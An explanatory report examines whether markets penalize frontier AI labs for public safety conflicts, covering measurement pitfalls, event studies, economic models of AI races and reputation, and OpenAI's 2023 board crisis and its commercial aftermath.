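# Do markets punish AI companies for visible conflict over safety?

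## What would count as a market penalty for safety conflict?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Since late 2023, several of these companies have gone through a safety conflict, meaning a publicly visible dispute, refusal, delay or pause for which someone involved gives safety as a reason. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Anthropic refused the US military's terms, and both companies have at some point held back work they could have continued.

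Many people in the industry assume that visible conflict over safety costs a company money, and that a lab that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. This assumption affects what labs promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Whether markets punish caution is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because most of these companies had no share price when the conflicts happened.

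### Who owns the labs

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, which also has a huge advertising business. xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its largest backers include Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It filed confidential paperwork for a share listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out listing in 2026, partly over safety, the Chinese news portal Phoenix reported (凤凰网, 2026, *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%*). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

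So for almost the whole period, anyone who wanted a daily market measure of OpenAI or Anthropic had to use the share prices of listed investors, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SoftBank, and listed suppliers, such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

These companies are tied to the labs in several ways, which makes their share prices hard to interpret. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Both also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and sell competing models. Anthropic's prospectus describes such partners as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If a business drops Claude for Gemini, Alphabet loses a little on its Anthropic stake and gains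 a little in its own sales, and outsiders can't tell from Alphabet's share price which effect was larger. Google's rental income wouldn't drop right away, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Customers, valuation and staff

A penalty could show up in three places: among a lab's customers, in its valuation, or among its staff.

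The best measure of a penalty from customers is the value of the contracts they cancel or decline to renew, together with how much the remaining customers spend. Analysts often use net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers pay this year divided by what they paid last year. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, conservatively put Anthropic's figure at 140% in June 2026, with an upper bound of 170%. At 140%, the increase in spending by customers who stayed far exceeds the revenue lost from those who left. Such a lab could suffer a real penalty, say a drop from 140% to 125%, and still report rapid growth. An outsider would probably miss that drop because it is smaller than the thirty-point range of the estimate.

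The measures in headlines are usually worse than this. Customers can call a rival's sales desk during a crisis without cancelling anything, and many businesses buy from several labs anyway. App downloads are a poor guide to revenue because most people who download a chatbot never pay for it, and PitchBook estimated that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from enterprises. Web traffic is a poor guide too. In March 2026 Claude drew 10% of visits to the leading AI platforms and ChatGPT drew 50%, according to Sensor Tower figures relayed by the news site Parameter. A month later Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to a count by the expenses company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's count is a better measure, but a company that halves its bill still counts as one customer.

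Run-rate revenue can also be misleading because it scales recent revenue, often a single month's, up to a year. Anthropic's reported run-rate of $47 billion in early May 2026 works out to about $3.9 billion a month, and one unusual month shifts the annual figure by twelve times as much. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. When that client reins in its spending, Anthropic's revenue will fall for a reason unrelated to safety.

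Valuation is easier to define than to observe because a private company gets a price only when it negotiates one with investors. Anthropic raised money at $380 billion in February 2026, and by early June its valuation was $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In between, it had a dispute with the Pentagon, released several new models and had months of sales growth, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. Companies also choose when to raise money, and if a lab in trouble waits, there is no valuation for that period.

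The accounts of listed investors have the same lag. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from marking up its holding after a funding round. The timing of these gains depends on when Anthropic raises money, so they are a very poor measure of investor sentiment in any particular week. Prediction markets offered a rough substitute before the listing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they implied a drop of about 4% in Anthropic's value when its third-quarter revenue came out.

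A penalty from staff would show up in the rate at which researchers leave in the months after a conflict compared with the months before, how senior they are, where they go, and whether the lab can still hire the people it wants. A threat to resign is weaker evidence than a resignation, and one resignation doesn't show that many people are leaving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, quit because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives, as reported in 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). If that counts as a penalty, it is a penalty for too little caution. A tally of departures "over safety" should therefore count him separately from someone who left because the lab was moving too slowly, since their reasons are opposite.

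### One pause, four kinds of loss

Even a perfect measure of the damage wouldn't show what caused it. Oxbow, a hypothetical lab, sells a coding model to businesses. An intruder copies customers' files from its systems. Oxbow discloses the breach, pauses training of its next model for three weeks to check its security, and delays the release. Two directors publicly call the pause an overreaction, and the chief executive threatens to quit. A government department, annoyed that Oxbow has also suspended a project for it, tells its contractors to stop using Oxbow's products.

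By the end of the quarter Oxbow has 100 fewer customers than it had planned for. Suppose someone could interview every one of the missing customers and get an honest answer:

| Why the customer is missing | Customers | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| The breach exposed its files | 40 | Cost of the incident |
| It wanted the new model and bought a rival's instead | 25 | Cost of caution |
| It feared that the company was falling apart | 20 | Cost of disorder |
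| The government told it to leave | 15 | Government retaliation |

A headline reading "Oxbow loses 100 customers after safety pause" would be accurate about the timing and would overstate the cost of caution fourfold.

The categories matter because the remedies differ. Oxbow could have avoided the cost of disorder by having a calmer board, without changing the pause. Better security would have prevented the cost of the incident. Government retaliation depends on who holds power and what the courts allow, and it needs its own category because a customer who leaves under a government order is not judging whether caution is good business. For example, *Anthropic files for IPO*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails from its models. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California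 ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation.

Real cases are harder to classify than those in the table. If Oxbow stopped training over the breach, customers who had shrugged it off might decide that it must be serious and leave. Their departure could count as a cost of caution or a cost of the incident. A workable rule is to ask whether they would have left anyway once they knew all the facts. If so, the loss belongs to the incident, because the pause only led them to learn those facts sooner. This rule is very hard to apply from outside the company.

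### The missing counterfactual

To measure the cost of caution, that rule requires comparing what happened to Oxbow with what would have happened if it had carried on training after the same breach. Comparing Oxbow after the pause with Oxbow before the breach mixes the effect of the pause with the effect of the breach. It also leaves out whatever the pause prevented, such as a second and worse breach.

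Fast growth makes a market penalty harder to detect, because a lab can be penalized heavily and still grow. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz nonetheless called this poor growth and attributed it to weaker models relative to competitors, with a possible seasonal dip. Even a 45% quarterly rise, which would rule out a penalty in most industries, can't do so here unless we can estimate how fast revenue would have grown without the conflict.

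A rival that didn't pause can stand in for Oxbow as it would have been without the pause, but this comparison overstates Oxbow's loss because the rival picks up some of the customers Oxbow loses. Economists call the fraction that goes to a particular rival the diversion ratio. If Oxbow and the rival each start with 1,000 customers and 25 move from Oxbow to the rival, the gap between them is 50, twice what Oxbow lost.

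### How an event study works

For companies with a share price, economists' standard method is an event study. It estimates how the share would have moved without the news, given market conditions that day, and treats the difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. The method assumes that prices in a rational market reflect an event's effects immediately (MacKinlay, 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*).

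McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out the usual procedure. The researcher takes a stretch of trading well before the event, for example from 250 to 50 days earlier, and fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The line has two numbers. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift when the market stands still. Then, for the day of the event:

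abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose a listed company, Dunmore, is worth $500 billion and owns 20% of Oxbow. Oxbow's last funding round valued it at $100 billion, so the stake is worth $20 billion. Dunmore's α is 0.02% a day and its β is 1.3. On the day Oxbow announces its pause, the market falls 1% and Dunmore falls 3%.

expected return = 0.02% + 1.3 × (−1%) = −1.28%

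abnormal return = −3% − (−1.28%) = −1.72%

The broader market's movement accounted for more than a third of the fall. If Dunmore's day-to-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2%, the remaining −1.72% is about 1.4 standard deviations from zero. Researchers usually want about two before they call a result significant.

An abnormal return of −1.72% on a $500 billion company is a loss of $8.6 billion, or 43% of Dunmore's whole stake in Oxbow. Either investors believed that a three-week pause wiped out nearly half of Oxbow's value, or something else about Dunmore worried them. The larger problem is that even a serious loss at Oxbow would barely move Dunmore's share price. If the pause cut Oxbow's value by a tenth, Dunmore would lose $2 billion, which is 0.4% of its own value and a third of one day's normal noise.

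### Where the method breaks down

McWilliams and Siegel list three assumptions behind any event study: the market is efficient, the event was a surprise, and nothing else of financial importance happened at the same time. They regard the last as perhaps the most critical. Their examples of confounding news include a major government contract and a change in a key executive, but in AI safety conflicts these are often the event being studied.

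Monday 14 September 2026 is an example of how hard it is to isolate the market's reaction to a safety conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in model development on the Saturday, when US markets were closed. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that by Monday morning Brent crude was above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and markets increasingly expected another interest rate rise that week. Amodei's call was also not a complete surprise, since Coxon had resigned the week before and the argument was already public. Subtracting the market's return only partly corrects for oil and interest rates, because some industries are more exposed to them than others. It also removes part of the effect being studied, because the big AI companies make up a large share of the main US indexes,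 and AI news that lowers their share prices lowers the indexes too.

A market penalty could also take the form of a standing discount, which an event study would miss because it detects only changes in price. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a US company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the shares less for this reason. A lab's shares could likewise trade at a steady discount because of its reputation for caution, yet show no abnormal return on the day it acts cautiously.

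A company without a share price also has no returns to study. Anthropic now has a share price, but fitting the line used to estimate its normal returns takes months of trading. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US indexes hit seven-month lows, but there is no way to estimate a normal return for that day. With the estimation period that McWilliams and Siegel describe, the first standard event study of Anthropic's own shares won't be possible until late 2027.

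Five of the nine safety conflicts below began within five weeks of each other in August and September 2026, so any sales figure for that quarter combines whatever effects they had. Nine is also a small sample, and McWilliams and Siegel warn that the usual significance tests assume large ones.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of OpenAI's long-term safety team, leave |
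| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon labels it a supply chain risk |
| April 2026 | Anthropic holds back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| Early September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for slower development of AI models |
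| Mid-September 2026 | Altman rules out a share listing for OpenAI in 2026, partly over safety |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

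## Why might caution cost a lab money, and why might it pay?

Caution may cost a lab money because a rival can release a model and take customers while the lab is still testing its own. It may also make a lab money by building trust, since customers who suspect a supplier of cutting corners will pay less or go elsewhere. Economists have modelled both effects. Which is larger depends on conditions such as whether buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

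### A race in which safety is a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions do not reduce the risk of disaster.

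A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical lab from the previous section, has a capability of 1.2 out of a maximum of 1.5. Its only rival, Harrow, has 0.8, and the two are fully hostile (e = 1). If both labs know both capabilities, Oxbow can set its safety level as high as its lead, 0.4. Its score is then 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which Harrow could match only by dropping all precautions, and that would make disaster certain. Oxbow therefore wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

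If the hostility is halved (e = 0.5), Oxbow can raise its safety to 0.8, which lowers the risk of disaster to 20%. Harrow would have to cut its own safety to 0.4 to draw level. Harrow values Oxbow's success half as much as its own, so winning with a 40% chance of success is worth no more to it than letting Oxbow win with an 80% chance. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a limit of 1.

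Now suppose the labs are fully hostile again, but each knows only its own capability. With two labs, each sets its safety at half its capability, so Oxbow chooses 0.6, Harrow chooses 0.4, and Oxbow wins with a 40% risk. If neither lab knows even its own capability, both choose µ/(e × n), where n is the number of labs, which gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% risk.

These figures are for one pair of labs. The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have had, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and the same maximum of 1.5.

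| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more hostility between them. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities also adds danger, which surprised the model's creators, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

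In the model, being more careful than a rival also lowers a lab's chance of winning. If nobody knows any capability and both labs start at a safety level of 0.75, Oxbow's chance falls from 50% to about 44% when it alone moves to 0.85. The drop is larger when labs are closely matched. If the maximum capability were 0.5 instead of 1.5, capability would matter less, and a safety level 0.1 above the rival's would cut Oxbow's chance to 32%.

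### What a delay costs when the race doesn't end

Real labs have customers, and a lab that comes second can still sell its products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing race with a contest in which each month of delay lowers a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. With three labs and the paper's baseline numbers, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33.3% if all three finish together. A lab that finishes one month behind two tied rivals wins about 31.7% of the time, so a single short pause would barely lower its odds.

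Gan chose the contest's sensitivity to delay, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in the model would put half of their computing power into research, the pace the paper had assumed. The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers. For a lab considering a pause, the more useful finding is that its rivals slow down only partly in response, so the delay hurts the lab's chances in the contest and reduces risk much less than if all three labs had slowed.

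Labs can also watch each other and react, which the 2013 model leaves out because each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

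Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and keeping pace with safety research means going half as fast, so the firms give up 5% a year in growth. If racing carries a yearly disaster risk equivalent to more than 5%, two evenly matched firms earn more by slowing down together than by racing forever. Whether either firm holds back also depends on what it could gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This is the reverse of the 2013 result on information. A firm that chooses only once has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close. When firms deal with each other repeatedly, that knowledge also lets each one check that the other is holding back.

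*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

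That pattern came from an unplanned analysis, and the players weren't running companies. But if it holds for labs, fear of losing ground could lead them to cut corners on safety even when the market penalty for caution is small.

### When a good reputation is worth more than cheating

None of these models includes customers who prefer a safe product. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what stops a firm from secretly lowering its quality when buyers can't check before they pay and no court will enforce the firm's promises. They argue that the firm must earn a premium, a price above what the product costs to make, and must expect to lose it if it cheats. They assume that buyers tell each other everything, so cheating one customer ends all future sales at the higher price. Even then, a firm that earns no premium will cheat, because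 it has no premium to lose.

If r is the yearly interest rate, honesty pays when:

yearly premium ÷ r > one year's profit from cheating ÷ (1 + r)

Suppose an AI lab called Oxbow earns an extra $200 million a year from its reputation for careful testing. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $2 billion today. If Oxbow secretly skipped the tests, it could make an extra $1.1 billion in the year before customers found out, but that is worth only $1 billion today, so it should keep testing.

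If the premium is likely to grow by 5% a year, it is worth $4 billion, which strengthens the case for staying honest. Klein and Leffler also note that growing firms need a smaller premium to stay honest. The case is weaker when owners are impatient. At an interest rate of 25%, which the owners of a very risky company might demand, the premium is worth $800 million, less than the $880 million from cheating.

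A known end date is worse still. If customers know that a firm will close next year, they expect it to cheat in its last year. The firm then has no reputation to protect in the year before, so they expect it to cheat then too, and so on back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that trust can survive if buyers know that the firm will close someday but not when.

I think this is the main crux between the race and reputation models:

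 whether competition in AI has a finish line. If Oxbow's leaders expect one company to win everything within two years, they can count on only two years of the premium, worth about $350 million, and cheating for $1 billion looks attractive. If they expect to sell models for decades, it doesn't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought that AI could well be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also noted that late movers sometimes do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and know more about the market.

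### Safety that buyers can't see, and harm to other people

Klein and Leffler's assumption that every buyer soon learns about cheating fits AI poorly. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compared AI models to aviation software, which passengers can't inspect either. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a bad way for customers to judge safety when accidents are rare and catastrophic. Even the labs may not know how safe their models are.

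Suppose customers might not discover that Oxbow skipped tests. If they don't, Oxbow keeps both the $1 billion and its premium from the following year on. With the numbers above, cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below 45%.

Reputation also gives a lab little reason to protect people who aren't its customers. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. If a quarter of the harm that Oxbow's tests prevent would fall on its customers, and they pay in proportion, the premium drops to $50 million a year. That is worth $500 million, half the value of cheating. Askell and colleagues expected companies to underinvest in preventing such harm unless the law made them pay for it.

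A public pause might help with the first problem, because customers can see it. Klein and Leffler argue that expensive shopfronts and advertising can reassure buyers, since a firm that has spent money it can't recover must be counting on future sales. A costly pause could reassure customers in a similar way, but it could also alert them to a danger they hadn't known about. The theory doesn't predict which reaction will be stronger.

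### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Many of a lab's customers are businesses that build its models into their own products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations.

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and then compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The firms bear all the costs of accidents, so the provider gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model.

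The provider may spend too little on safety because it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose $100 million of extra safety training would save the travel agencies a total of $250 million, and the provider's bargaining position lets it capture 30% of that. It would get back $75 million and lose $25 million, so it doesn't invest, even though the provider and the agencies together would be $150 million better off. The agencies would be willing to share the cost, but each negotiates its fee separately, so they never make that deal.

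Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. Most of its gain comes at their expense, so agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. With five agencies and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency values a cut in accident costs about 2.3 times as highly as the industry as a whole would.

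More competition shrinks each firm's profits and sales, which gives each one less reason to invest in safety, and in some cases total safety spending falls. The provider, by contrast, has more reason to invest when there are more firms, because its training helps all of them at once.

Tsoy's model leaves out much of what makes caution controversial. It excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI won't drive any of the firms out of business. Safety costs money but never delays a release or makes the AI less useful, so the provider can't fall behind by being careful. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. That version requires switching to be difficult, because otherwise the providers would compete away all their profits. The results are therefore better evidence about everyday reliability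 than about whether a lab should hold back a dangerous model.

### The cost of being cautious alone

Askell and colleagues argue that competition encourages responsible development when customers can recognize safety and want it, and when companies pay for the harm they cause. It undermines responsible development when being first is very valuable, the leading companies are close together and much of the harm falls on outsiders. They point to the pharmaceutical industry, where speed also matters but regulation, liability and market pressure have kept safety above a minimum level.

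Even labs that would all prefer to be careful may fail to do so, because each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose Oxbow and Harrow would each earn $10 billion if both were cautious and $5 billion if both raced. If only one is cautious, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $8 billion. The racer does worse than it would under joint caution because a disaster could hurt both companies. If p is the probability that Harrow will be cautious, caution is the better choice for Oxbow when:

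10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 5(1 − p)

Caution pays better for Oxbow if it is more than 60% confident that Harrow will also be cautious. If a lab that was cautious alone would earn $4 billion instead of $2 billion, Oxbow would need only 33% confidence. But if racing against a cautious rival earned $12 billion instead of $8 billion, Oxbow would earn more by racing, however confident it was in Harrow.

The size of the market penalty for caution matters even to labs that want to cooperate. A lab that overestimates what it would lose by being cautious alone will demand too much assurance from its rivals, and may race when it doesn't need to.

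### What the theory predicts

If a lab delays a release, programmers and other customers who want the strongest model and can switch easily will probably leave once a rival releases something better. They probably won't leave on the day the lab announces a training pause, because the pause doesn't change the product they already use. If sales drop immediately, disorder at the lab or the incident itself is a more likely cause than caution.

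Businesses that use a lab's model to serve their own customers should reward safety work that reduces their own accidents, by paying more or staying longer, but care much less about precautions that protect strangers. A customer has a reason to leave if a lab refuses its terms, but other customers have a reason to stay if they take the refusal as a sign that the lab will keep its promises to them too. These economic models explain little about people who switch chatbots because they admire a company's politics.

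Other companies' share prices are the most informative evidence of how investors interpret a lab's pause. If the pause only shifts business to competitors, the cautious lab's value should fall and its rivals' should rise. Chip suppliers' shares should barely move, since the rivals would need the chips instead. If the pause convinces investors that all advanced models are more dangerous than they thought, the rivals' shares should fall too. A credible plan for every lab to slow down should hurt chip suppliers most, and it could help the labs if investors think the race is destroying value. Investors who expect a quick, winner-take-all contest should punish delay more than those who expect decades of repeat business.

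None of these models includes staff, but the same reasoning applies to them. Staff can see much more of a lab's safety work than customers can, so they should react sooner when it gets worse. Researchers who joined because of a lab's safety promises would probably leave if it broke them, either for more cautious employers or for work outside the industry. Researchers who mainly want to build the most capable models, or whose shares depend on the lab winning, would probably leave for faster rivals after a pause.

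## What did OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 cost the company?

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the company came within days of losing most of its staff, but its actual losses were much smaller. Almost all the staff stayed, revenue kept growing, and an employee share sale that commentators had expected to fail went ahead in February 2024 at the planned price. Most of the damage, threatened or real, came from doubt about whether the company would survive.

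### Five days in November

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The board's job was to advance OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and its independent directors held no shares.

On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day and three researchers followed him, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

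Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Murati tried to arrange it. The board rejected Altman's terms, which included a new board, and on Sunday evening it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

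The board agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that D'Angelo stayed and that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Was the firing about safety?

The only reason the directors gave in OpenAI's (2023) announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, so other explanations spread. GZERO Media's *Ask ChatGPT* relayed insiders' claims that Altman had been moving "too fast" and that Sutskever thought he was downplaying the technology's dangers.

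In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors and said that for years Altman had withheld information from them and sometimes lied to them (Fortune, 2024). For example, she said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman appears to have accepted that point, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one. Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

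By then OpenAI had already announced, in March 2024, the findings of a review by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

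The review's findings warrant some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also released only a summary of the findings, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. But the summary conflicts with Toner's account less than it seems to, because a director can believe that every product on sale is safe and still want to fire a chief executive who misleads the board about the company's safety checks.

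More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company went to trial. Musk owns a competitor, but the witnesses were under oath. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior executives had complained, according to Piedmont Exedra. She added that the board doubted it could control the company when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying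 to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The most plausible reading is that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and that this mattered so much to them partly because some of it was about safety. On that reading, the firing was a conflict over safety, although the directors took no commercial precautions such as stopping a training run, withdrawing a product or announcing a delay.

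### Customers who called and customers who left

On the Monday of the crisis, the business news site The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Its source was one unnamed person "familiar with the situation". The reporters didn't say whether this person worked for Anthropic, which stood to gain from the story. They also didn't say how much these customers spent or how many business customers OpenAI had in total. Other unnamed people told them that customers had approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller AI company, and that many were considering Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

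Azure sold access to OpenAI's own models, so a customer who moved there would have kept the same technology and bought it from a company that nobody expected to collapse. Some moves were also unrelated to the crisis. *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley had planned to shift to Microsoft's services well before it.

Customers who spoke to reporters and researchers mostly worried about stability. Charlie Dolan, the founder of DSQ Solutions, had chosen OpenAI for its "perceived stability" and was now discussing a switch to Azure and Anthropic, according to *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs* (Lazzaro, 2023). The research firm ETR quickly collected comments from corporate technology managers, and theCUBE Research published them in *The OpenAI meltdown…Winners & losers in the battle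 for AI supremacy*. One manager called OpenAI "dead from my point of view" after three chief executives in three days. Another complained that the company hadn't explained the decision, and a third planned to hedge by using several suppliers. These are only a few anecdotes, but none of the managers quoted complained that OpenAI was becoming too careful.

Rivals tried to win over OpenAI's customers. Google's sales team matched OpenAI's prices and offered cloud credits to customers who switched, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Desmond's *ChatGPT Competitors See Opportunity in Management Churn*. Amazon set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers. Such offers can cost a company money even if no customers leave, because customers can use them to negotiate discounts, but no public figures show whether OpenAI gave any.

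Nobody has published a count of the customers who left. On 29 November Altman told staff, in a message that OpenAI made public, that the company "did not lose a single customer". That can't be true if it includes individual subscribers, since some cancel in any two-week period. Altman may have meant large business accounts. Even so, he had an interest in making the claim, and he made it only twelve days after his firing, when a company that had decided to leave might still have been testing a replacement.

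Revenue is better evidence. The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.3 billion in mid-October to more than $1.6 billion by late December, under a headline saying that customers had shrugged off the drama. The later figure must come from a month during or after the crisis, but it would still miss businesses that were waiting for a contract to expire before leaving. Much of the growth also came from ChatGPT, and demand just before the crisis was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new paid sign-ups, so it could have quickly replaced some of the customers it lost.

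Figures from 2024 make it less likely that customers left after a delay. Sign-ups to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, rose from around 150,000 people in January to more than 600,000 by April, according to Fortune (2024). By June, Altman had told staff that annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, according to Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*.

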